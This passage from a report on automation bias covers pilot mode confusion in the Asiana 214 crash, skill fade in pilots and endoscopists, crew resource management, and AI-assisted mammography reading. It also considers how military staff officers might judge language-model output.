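The two claims also concern partly different kinds of training. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency. But practice with an aid that works is a poor test of failure exposure, since it mainly teaches people that checking is unnecessary. The aircrew study that found no benefit from training used explanation and prompts. We can infer little from either result about trainees who have watched the machine get something wrong and had to deal with the consequences.

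A more serious objection to relying on failure exposure is the review's finding that complacency arises when people have several tasks to do at once. Exposure may persuade people that checking is worth the effort, but it does not give them more time or fewer tasks. The Berlin training experiments kept the extra tasks light and did not vary them, so they cannot show whether trained students would keep checking with twice as much to do. Until someone tests that, it is reasonable to conclude that failure exposure usefully reduces errors, but that organisations still need a safeguard for when a trained person does not check, or checks but misses the problem.

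The gains in Berlin depended on instructors who knew how the aid could fail and could stage each failure, and on trainees who could diagnose the faults without the aid.

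## Teaching pilots how cockpit automation works

The diagnostic aid in the Berlin experiments could be right, wrong or silent. Cockpit automation can also mislead a crew while working as designed, because it behaves differently in each of its many settings. Knowing that machines sometimes fail does not help much with this. Pilots need an accurate mental model of what the system does, why, and when it stops doing it.

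### Modes and mode confusion

Two systems do most of the routine flying in an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, which set the aircraft's direction and the angle of its nose. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set engine power. Each has several modes. One autopilot mode holds an altitude, and another follows a radio beam down to the runway. Pilots select modes on a panel, but some modes change automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches the altitude the crew set. A display in front of each pilot, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active.

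The two systems also interact, most importantly in controlling speed. An aircraft can hold its speed by varying engine power, or by leaving the power alone and varying the angle of the nose, since raising the nose slows the aircraft and lowering it speeds it up. A pilot who thinks engine power is controlling speed, when the nose angle actually is, may take over the nose angle and leave nothing controlling speed.

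Mode awareness means knowing which setting the automation is in and what it will do next. Mode confusion is a lapse in that knowledge, and an automation surprise occurs when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), that the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic", which led him to switch off automatic speed control without meaning to.

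The pilot was a captain still learning the 777, and his supervising captain was on his first flight as an instructor. Air traffic control had told them to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then the aircraft was much too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that. In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports how two of the investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, reconstructed his thinking.

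| What the pilot did | What the automation did | What the pilot expected |
|---|---|---|
| Selected flight level change | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet | Minimum thrust and a faster descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle went into HOLD and stopped controlling speed | The autothrottle would take speed control back |
| Left the levers at idle as the aircraft slowed | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD | The autothrottle would "wake up" and keep the speed safe |

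The last expectation was nearly right, because the 777's autothrottle normally engages by itself if the speed stays too low for one second, and restores the speed the crew has selected, which was 137 knots on this approach. It does not do this in HOLD mode. Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added the mode so that pilots could adjust thrust by hand without disconnecting the autothrottle. Informa Markets points out that, paradoxically, the autothrottle would have engaged by itself if the pilot had disconnected it completely, but not while it was connected and in HOLD.

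The word HOLD appeared in green in front of both captains. Neither they nor the relief first officer behind them noticed it. At 500 feet the airspeed was briefly correct, so a glance at it would have been reassuring, but the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. The speed kept falling. By Cox's count, 28 seconds passed after it dropped below 137 knots before the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

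### What the crew had learned about the autothrottle

All three pilots told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged and held the speed. Cox found that many other 777 pilots at the airline shared the misunderstanding, and he traced it to their training. Boeing's operating manual was unclear about HOLD preventing the autothrottle's wake-up feature from working, the airline's slides left this out, and the simulator session showed the feature working but never showed the exception. The pilot flying told investigators that the demonstration had "astonished" him. Seeing the protection work without seeing its limit probably left him more trusting than if he had seen no demonstration at all.

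The gap in understanding extended beyond Asiana. According to FlightGlobal, board member Robert Sumwalt said a test pilot at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not understood the same feature on the Boeing 787. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the feature was widely known.

One of Asiana's ground instructors knew about the exception because he had run into it several times on his own approaches. He warned his students about it, including the pilot who later flew the accident approach, but nobody put the warning into the company's manuals or asked Boeing about it. The verbal warning failed, much as one had in the false-fire experiment, though it is impossible to know how clearly the pilot remembered it during the accident approach.

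Investigators put different weight on the misunderstanding. Bramble thinks the crew's beliefs largely explain why nobody watched the speed, because people look where they expect something to change. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Cox finds the delay harder to excuse because the runway was in full view, several instruments showed that the aircraft was low and slow, and the crew could have landed safely by restoring normal thrust at 500 feet, whatever the autothrottle was doing. If Cox is right, a pilot who misunderstands the automation can still be safe by checking the speed and acting on it. But the two accounts are compatible, since a false belief can stop a pilot from making that check.

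The NTSB also found other causes, including fatigue, weak supervision by the instructor and too little practice at visual approaches, so the accident does not show how much difference better teaching of the autothrottle would have made. The NTSB recommended both simpler design and better training. Asiana put more of the blame on design and argued, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), that the autothrottle should have kept the proper speed even after the pilot put it in hold mode. Such a change would protect pilots who had forgotten the lesson or never heard it.

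### What airlines teach

When the accident happened, a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots was finishing a review of cockpit automation. The FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, which appeared two months later, updated a 1996 study and drew on accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews. The group found that mode confusion errors "continue to occur", that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, and that current training might not give them the knowledge to manage it. It also found that commercial flying had never been safer and that pilots regularly prevent problems from becoming accidents. To improve mode awareness, it recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback in the longer term.

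The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) turns much of this into non-binding advice for airlines. Pilots should be able to interpret each label on the mode display, describe what the mode does to the rest of the aircraft, and anticipate the next change. They should also know whether engine power or nose angle is controlling the speed, the distinction that mattered at San Francisco.

One habit meant to put this knowledge to use is announcing mode changes aloud. Asiana's procedures already required these callouts, but the pilot did not say "flight level change" when he selected it, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. A callout might have led one of the other two pilots to question the choice. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce callouts in training. The FAA also advises pilots to check the display after every selection and again after any distraction,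 since pressing the right button may still produce a different mode from the one intended.

Pilots also learn how much automation to use. Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much as possible, and the NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Many airlines have taught automation as a series of levels, from hand-flying to everything on. The FAA now discourages rigid levels, because pilots can switch the parts on and off independently. Flight 214 matched none of these levels in its last minute, when the autopilot was off, the autothrottle was connected but dormant, and a display of steering guidance was on for one pilot and off for the other. If the crew had turned off both pilots' guidance at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots, another rule that Boeing's manuals for pilots did not mention.

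When the automation does something unexpected, pilots should return it to its previous state or disconnect it, and work out why afterwards. This only works if they can fly well without it. The FAA therefore wants airlines to identify suitable occasions for hand-flying on ordinary flights, and the NTSB asked Asiana to give its pilots more hand-flying both in training and on regular flights.

Active monitoring combines these habits. The FAA advises pilots to fly the aircraft mentally while the autopilot flies it physically, forming an expectation of what should happen next and comparing it with the instruments. If the two differ, the pilot should act. This works only if the expectation is correct, and the Asiana crew expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. The FAA therefore also recommends reasonableness checks, in which pilots consider whether a result makes sense given everything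 else they know. A pilot can judge that idle engines are wrong for a steady final approach without knowing anything about HOLD.

A working paper for the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, called on states to identify and mitigate "automation dependency". A later study by an ICAO working group found that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology. Massy-Beresford and Broderick, in *ICAO Study*, summarise it as finding that many pilots depend too heavily on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

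It is harder to establish how much teaching pilots the system's logic reduces mode errors. The FAA derived its guidance from accidents and incidents, which show what confused particular crews but not how many errors a better course would have prevented. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of their learning came from that experience rather than the classroom. But comfort is a poor measure of understanding, since the Asiana pilot was confident about a protection that did not exist in the mode he was using.

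To test this directly, researchers would teach one group of pilots why the modes behave as they do and another group only which buttons to press. Months later, instructors would stage unexpected mode changes in a simulator and count how many each group noticed. Given the Asiana crash, the first group's course would also have to cover exceptions to the modes' normal behavior and let pilots experience them, as the Berlin trainees experienced missed alarms. Otherwise, a lesson on how the system normally works could increase misplaced trust.

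### Which skills fade

Pilots who take over from automation must control the aircraft by hand and work out where it is and what is wrong. These abilities may fade at different rates. In 2014, researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center and two Californian universities published a study of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. The pilots flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation, alongside a co-pilot who did what they asked but offered no advice.

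Pilots' hand-flying skills remained fairly good. While arriving in the airport area, pilots missed 8% of their speed targets by more than ten knots with the automation on and 15% when flying entirely by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. According to the published table, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets without steering guidance and 2 of 32 with it, but the accompanying text reverses the two conditions.

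Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and a chart instead of the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon, but seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they had lost the habit of keeping track of where they were and what came next.

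The researchers then gave each pilot three faulty instruments, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce the fault.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Visibly checked other instruments | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% |

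Nearly all the pilots noticed the symptoms, so a lack of vigilance was not the main problem. Three-quarters of them still followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not visibly checked another altimeter. With the false airspeed reading, 15 of the 16 slowed until the stall warning went off, and half triggered it at least four times. The researchers probably undercounted checks, because they recorded only comments and head movements, and some pilots identified the altimeter fault without either.

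The contrast between the two kinds of skill is persuasive but has two weaknesses. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised navigating by beacon, so the skill that lasted had also had more practice. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study shows weak performance but can only suggest a decline. Other evidence on hand-flying is less reassuring. *Flying the Needles* (2016), based on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skill. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1998 Australian survey in which 43% of pilots said their manual flying had declined after they moved to advanced aircraft.

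The NASA team also asked pilots, roughly every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates maintain their reasoning skills by using them. The correlations would also appear if less capable pilots were more easily distracted. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better with the faults, perhaps because such training repeats a few familiar failures. That group had only seven pilots, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

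### Colonoscopy as the medical parallel

Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the video of the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, covering only procedures done without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

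The doctors were not randomly assigned, so other changes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the extra workload might be responsible. Doctors also used the software in more than half of the later procedures, and the patients examined without it may have differed from the rest.

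A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's before and after results differed by more than chance would explain.

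Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether, so any temporary loss of skill could have worn off. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors relied little on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and so would have lost little skill by using it. The trial's evidence is also limited because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Together, the studies make loss of skill among experienced doctors plausible, but neither shows that it lasts.

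Trainees may never acquire a skill if AI does the work that would have taught them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of an ability. A military captain who joins a staff and has a model draft every mission analysis may likewise never learn to recognise a poor one. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors, much as the FAA recommends hand-flying for pilots.

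### What a mental model of a language model could contain

In HOLD mode, the autothrottle does not protect the aircraft's speed, an exception that caught out the Asiana crew. An instructor can state this rule in one sentence, demonstrate it in a simulator and test whether pilots remember it. A language model has no comparable published logic, and no display changes when it moves from recalling a fact to inventing one. The same request can produce a sound answer one day and a flawed one the next.

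Staff officers can still find out which model and version they are using, which documents it can access, whether it can run calculations in separate software, and how much of the earlier conversation still affects its answers. This information is the nearest equivalent to a mode display, although officers usually have to look for it. For example, an officer who knows that the model is working from its own earlier summaries has a reason to return to the original reports.

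Officers can also learn patterns in the errors. For example, fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, as Donovan's guessed movement times showed. People often judge a colleague's work partly by how well it reads, and officers need to unlearn that habit for machine text.

Another regularity is that a model may rank three courses of action differently if the officer changes their order or describes one as "bold" instead of "risky". The officer can test for this by asking again in different words. If the ranking changes, it was never well founded. If it stays the same, it is stable but could still be wrong, because both answers came from the same model and could share a mistake.

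Models' answers also tend to match the user's view. If a planner writes "we think the northern route is best, please check", the reply is likely to contain reasons to choose it. The remedy is to ask for a comparison without revealing a preference, or for the strongest case against the plan. This matters more in a headquarters than in a cockpit, because a model's assessment may shift towards what the commander has said in the prompt, whereas an altimeter's reading does not depend on what the captain hopes to see.

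These tendencies are much less useful than a rule. The rule about HOLD identifies when a pilot has to take over, but someone who knows that models make fluent errors learns only that any given paragraph may be wrong. That is close to the general warning that had little effect on professional pilots. The tendencies will probably help most when trainers turn them into fixed habits, such as never stating a preference in the first prompt, as airlines turned mode awareness into callouts.

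Some users do learn where their models are weak. The brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that did not use its models to develop courses of action had a rough mental model of them, so the staff knew what work to withhold. But that mental model was based on one commander's impression, and the next version of the software may make it obsolete.

A course could measure whether officers have learned to predict failures. Before seeing any answers, they would mark which of 50 staff questions they expected the model to get wrong, and trainers would compare their predictions with those of officers who had not taken the course. The scoring would have to penalise false alarms as well as missed failures. A second round with new questions and a newer model would show whether the officers had learned something general or had memorised the faults of one version.

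If officers turn out to predict failures poorly, they could fall back on an approach in the FAA's guidance. The FAA acknowledges that airlines cannot train pilots for every malfunction, and asks pilots to recognise the results of a failure even when they do not know its cause. For a staff officer, this means judging the plan rather than the model, for example by noticing that a convoy would have to average 90 kilometres an hour on mountain tracks to arrive at the predicted time.

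Pilots can learn to anticipate their automation because its logic stays the same from one flight to the next and cockpit displays show which mode the automation is in.

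## Crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use all available people and information, share tasks and challenge one another. Airlines developed it to deal with domineering captains and co-pilots who did not speak up, and later extended it to the use of automation. On Asiana flight 214, a supervising captain was responsible for catching a colleague's mistakes and a relief pilot sat behind them, but the crew did not correct the falling airspeed in time to prevent the crash.

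### Where it came from

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-79-47* (1979), the captain had failed to properly monitor the fuel or respond to the crew's remarks about it. The other two flight crew members had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or not made their concern clear to him. The NTSB listed five earlier accidents in which the "crew concept" had failed and asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach captains participative management and other crew members assertiveness.

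Crew resource management was a break with custom. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the memoir of a pilot from an earlier era, whose duties as co-pilot were to work the landing gear and flaps on command and keep "the log, the flight plan, and my mouth shut".

NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, describes early courses that borrowed heavily from corporate management training. Pilots diagnosed their own managerial style and played a game called "Lost on the Moon", ranking supplies by their value for survival. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses covered briefings, workload and decisions in flight, and in the early 1990s several airlines added modules on automation.

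### What a course contains

The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) divides the training into classroom teaching, regular practice with feedback, and reinforcement in everyday flying. It warns that classroom teaching alone does not change attitudes for long.

Crews learn to begin with a briefing. The captain explains what could go wrong on this flight and who will do what, and invites questions. In a highly automated aircraft, the briefing also covers when the crew will switch systems off and which flight computer entries one pilot must say aloud and the other acknowledge. Crews also learn to share tasks, to say when they or a colleague have too much to do, and to use less automation when programming it would take too much attention.

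Training in challenging other crew members addresses the Portland accident most directly. Junior crew members practise stating a concern and persisting until the crew has resolved it, and captains practise both giving and receiving challenges. The FAA wants pilots' manuals to state that nobody will face repercussions for appropriate questioning.

Checklists use a simpler form of challenge and response, in which one pilot reads out an item and the other checks it and answers. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), an advisory circular on procedures and monitoring, recommends answering with the actual setting rather than "set" or "checked". The Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in would have struggled to answer that way.

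Crews then practise in line-oriented flight training, where a complete crew flies a realistic simulator trip in their normal roles while problems develop. Afterwards they watch a recording and critique themselves with an instructor's help. The FAA suggests erasing the recordings so that pilots will speak candidly. It also suggests scenarios such as a blocked pitot tube, the sensor that measures airspeed, so CRM can include some exposure to failures.

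### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

Two-pilot crews divide the work between a pilot flying and a second pilot, whom airlines used to call the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) argued that this name "misses the point", because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important the second pilot's monitoring is. The agency now prefers "pilot monitoring".

Automation made the division of duties between the pilots more important. When the autopilot is on, neither pilot is moving the controls, and both can easily drift into other tasks. The 2017 circular therefore makes the pilot flying responsible for the flight path even then. The pilot monitoring compares the aircraft's behaviour and the automation's modes with what the crew intended, calls out any difference and intervenes if necessary. Monitoring pilots should also consider that a display may be wrong and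 look for evidence that confirms or contradicts it.

The circular gives an example of an escalating challenge. The pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", meaning that the aircraft is slightly above its proper path to the runway. The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and adjust the path. If two successive challenges get no response, the airline's procedures may have the pilot monitoring announce "I have control, going around" and abandon the landing. A first officer can take control from a captain this way. With this rule, the junior pilot does not have to work out, with seconds left, whether contradicting a superior is acceptable.

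Monitoring is still hard, and research for the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, concluded that highly reliable automation makes it harder. The FAA adds that people are poor at watching for rare deviations, and asks airlines to remove distractions. One airline dropped a required passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, because it occupied one pilot just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely to arrive.

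Rank also still affects the monitoring role. A doctoral thesis, *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, found that in most serious events between 2000 and 2020 the captain was flying and the co-pilot monitoring, the same pattern researchers found in the 1990s. This may be because co-pilots are slower to challenge captains than captains are to challenge them, although captains may also choose to fly the more difficult sectors themselves. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Cranfield and Delft universities, cites a study in which many co-pilots hesitated to speak up when the captain had not made it feel safe to do so.

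### What the evaluations found

Evaluators usually ask whether trainees liked a course, what they learned, whether they behaved differently and whether safety improved. Three reviews cover most of these questions. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) examined 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) statistically pooled 16 evaluations. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute hospital care.

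| Outcome | 2006 review, 28 accounts | 2008 review, 16 studies | 2014 review, 20 hospital studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees' reactions | Generally positive | 4 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Mixed (learning as a whole) | Medium effect | Large effect (1.05) |
| Attitudes | Mixed (learning as a whole) | Large effect | Small effect (0.22) |
| Behaviour | Mixed | Large effect | Large effect (1.25) |
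| Safety or patient outcomes | Could not be established | Not analysed | Insufficient evidence |

The figures in brackets are differences measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 means that the average trained person behaves better, on the study's scale, than about 89% of untrained people. That is a very large effect for a training course, and some of it may come from how researchers ran the studies. Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, judged the hospital research inconclusive because the study designs were weak and few researchers had observed staff directly. O'Connor and colleagues complained that studies often left out the data needed to calculate an effect, so the 16 they could use may not be typical.

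Helmreich and colleagues point out that crews may coordinate well under assessment but not on ordinary flights. They prefer line audits, in which observers join normal flights and nothing they see counts against the pilots. These audits showed the desired changes in behaviour when CRM included simulator sessions and recurrent training. But when the same researchers surveyed pilots several years after their first course, acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even with refresher training. A small group in every airline rejected CRM altogether, and remedial courses had little effect on them.

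There is less evidence on safety itself. Individual studies have reported benefits, and *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes* cites some that found lower mortality. However, too few hospital studies measure patient outcomes well to settle whether the training helps patients.

Accident rates cannot show whether crew resource management training works, because crashes are too rare and courses too varied. Suppose an airline has one major accident every ten years on average, and a course halves the risk. The chance of a decade without an accident would be 37% before the course and 61% after it, so an accident-free decade would be weak evidence that the course had worked. The whole industry has more accidents to count, but aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance have improved over the same period. Incident reports are more plentiful, but pilots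 file them voluntarily, so a rise could mean that pilots made more errors or that they reported more of them.

Accident investigations tend to understate how well crew resource management (CRM) works, because they leave out flights that a good challenge from a crew member saved. SKYbrary's *SE199* (2022), a page on an aviation safety reference site, cites a study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents which found that CRM had often been ineffective.

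### Better teamwork and automation bias

None of the three reviews lists automation bias among its outcomes, and no study measuring CRM's effect on it has been found. It is therefore unclear whether crews who challenge each other will also challenge the machine.

The closest evidence is discouraging. The automation modules of the 1990s taught pilots to verify and acknowledge every programming change, and to fly by hand when busy instead of reprogramming the flight computer. Helmreich and colleagues report that a significant percentage of pilots observed on normal flights did neither consistently. The observations did not include an untrained group for comparison, so CRM may still have helped. In the experiments on automation bias, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, and professional crews still followed the false fire message.

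The Portland and San Francisco accidents suggest why the inference may fail. On flight 173, two crew members had information about the fuel that the captain was not using, the situation CRM courses address. On Asiana 214, all three pilots believed that the autothrottle would maintain their speed, so none of them had a disagreement to voice. Automation bias often works this way, because both pilots read the same display and trust it for the same reasons. Assertiveness helps only after somebody has checked a different source and noticed a conflict. The monitoring pilot is supposed to do this, but the evaluations do not show whether trained crews check the automation against other instruments more often than untrained crews.

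### Automation as a crew member

Some researchers want to extend CRM to the machine. According to *Managing human error in aviation* (1997), CRM in automated cockpits already promoted the idea of automation as a crew member. The most detailed version of this idea comes from NASA's work on human-autonomy teaming, in which people and software are supposed to back each other up as good human crews do. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues go through the skills taught to human crews and ask what each would require of software.

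One of the two main parts of Shively and colleagues' proposal is two-way communication between the pilot and the software. If a passenger falls ill and the crew has to choose another airport, the pilot may know more than the software about nearby hospitals and needs a way to enter that information. The software should give its reasons and its level of confidence. The proposal includes a "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a possible course of action and the software estimates its risk, fuel use and arrival time.

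The other part is the working agreement, a rule written in advance about who does what and when. For example, the software may follow a route on its own until it detects a hazard, when it must alert the pilot and wait for approval. Another agreement could set how large a saving must be before the software proposes a new route, so that it does not interrupt the crew every time the wind shifts.

The paper is a design proposal and does not test whether crews who work this way make fewer errors. Pollitt and colleagues' 2026 narrative review, which covers AI as one of several themes, has a similar limitation. They chose which studies to include, and the case for AI-specific CRM rests on argument and forecasts. They expect future courses to teach pilots to challenge, verify and manage AI outputs, and warn that highly autonomous cockpits could amplify automation bias. They also describe an already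 overloaded syllabus and cite complaints that many operators teach CRM as a "checkbox" exercise through lectures or e-learning. AI training could easily be handled the same way.

Calling software a teammate may also encourage social loafing and lead crews to treat the software's agreement as a second opinion. A human co-pilot's agreement is informative because the co-pilot has checked the instruments separately and would also die in a crash. Software that shares the pilot's data may repeat any error in them, and a language model that leans towards its user's view is an even weaker check on the pilot. The proposals address these risks only in part. Shively and colleagues intend the software to contradict the pilot when necessary, but concede that more research is needed on how to make the pilot listen.

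Working agreements look more useful for staff officers than calling the software a teammate, because they do not depend on the software having judgement. A headquarters could let a model summarise incoming reports, but require a named intelligence analyst to compare any enemy position in the summary with the original report before the summary goes to the commander.

### A cockpit crew and a military staff

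Rank is the obvious difference between a cockpit and a military staff, but it is easy to exaggerate. A cockpit has a captain and a first officer, while a staff has several layers of rank beneath the commander. A staff officer who contradicts a superior may be contradicting the person who writes his or her next evaluation, which is seldom true of a first officer. But even civilian airlines needed decades of training to get first officers to speak up, and they have not fully succeeded. Military organisations have also long taught assertiveness. It is one of seven skills in the CRM framework that the US armed forces adopted for aircrew in the 1990s, although Pollitt and colleagues cite a 2019 assessment that found the model "largely unchanged for several decades".

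American officers learn to give candid advice before the commander decides and to carry out the decision afterwards. The planning process also includes formal opposition in the war game, where the intelligence officer usually plays the enemy commander and tries to defeat the plan. Staffs lose that opposition when they skip the war game, as Harrell describes. The players who used Donovan found the flaw in its plan, but one of them gave the software's authority more weight than the challenge.

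Some evidence links deference to people with deference to machines. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots from national cultures with strong respect for authority, or a strong preference for fixed rules, used automation more unquestioningly than other pilots. The finding compares countries rather than ranks and may reflect differences in airline training, so it is only a reason to look for the same pattern in military headquarters.

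Team size affects how CRM works more than rank does. Two pilots sit side by side and see the same displays, while a battalion staff has dozens of people and a division headquarters hundreds, often spread over several tents or sites. A larger staff has more chances to catch an error, since the logistics officer, for example, may know that a bridge cannot carry the fuel trucks in the model's plan. But each section can also more easily assume that another has checked. When one cell passes its plan to the next by leaving files in a shared folder, there is no equivalent of a cockpit callout, and the recipients may not know which paragraphs a model wrote.

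A pilot monitoring an approach has seconds to act, whereas a military planner often has hours and can telephone the unit that sent a report. Language models may reduce that time, because commanders who can get a warning order out in half an hour may start to expect one that quickly.

Cockpits and military staffs differ most in what happens when a challenge is ignored. Cockpit procedures can specify the words of a challenge, the number of attempts and when the junior pilot takes control. A staff officer can argue, go to the chief of staff or object in writing, but cannot take command after two unanswered challenges. Military staffs could still adopt the earlier steps by naming a monitor for each product that a model helps write and agreeing on wording that obliges the product's author to stop and answer.

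CRM's measured gains in teamwork depended on crews who practised together in fixed roles, and faded when nobody reinforced them.

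## A second reader in breast screening

In breast screening, the second person's only job is to check. Two radiologists assess the same mammogram (a breast X-ray). European guidelines recommend this double reading so that screening misses fewer cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Germany. The two radiologists first read the images separately. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In some other programmes, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

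Researchers judge the result by sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers find, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom they correctly clear. They also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Even with two readers, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

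### Three uses of AI

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish three ways of adding AI to this process:

- As a prompt, the software marks suspicious areas on the image, usually with a score, and the radiologist sees the marks while deciding.
- As triage, the software sorts mammograms by risk before anybody reads them, so that radiologists can spend more time on the risky ones.
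- As one of the two readers, the software makes its own decision and a radiologist makes the other.

Prompts are the oldest of the three. American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of marking software, but Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. One reason may be what *The message matters* calls the over-reliance effect. Compared with reading without software, readers miss fewer of the cancers it marks but more of those it fails to mark. These additional misses are omission errors, and the older software produced them long before modern AI.

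### What wrong prompts do to readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the best-known early experiment with AI advice, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from AI software. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

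| Experience of the radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. The danger in a clinic is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because real software is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and a grade that is off by one step does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The experiment also didn't compare wrong advice with no advice, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 images alone.

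*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with real software. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it at least six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity on these fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

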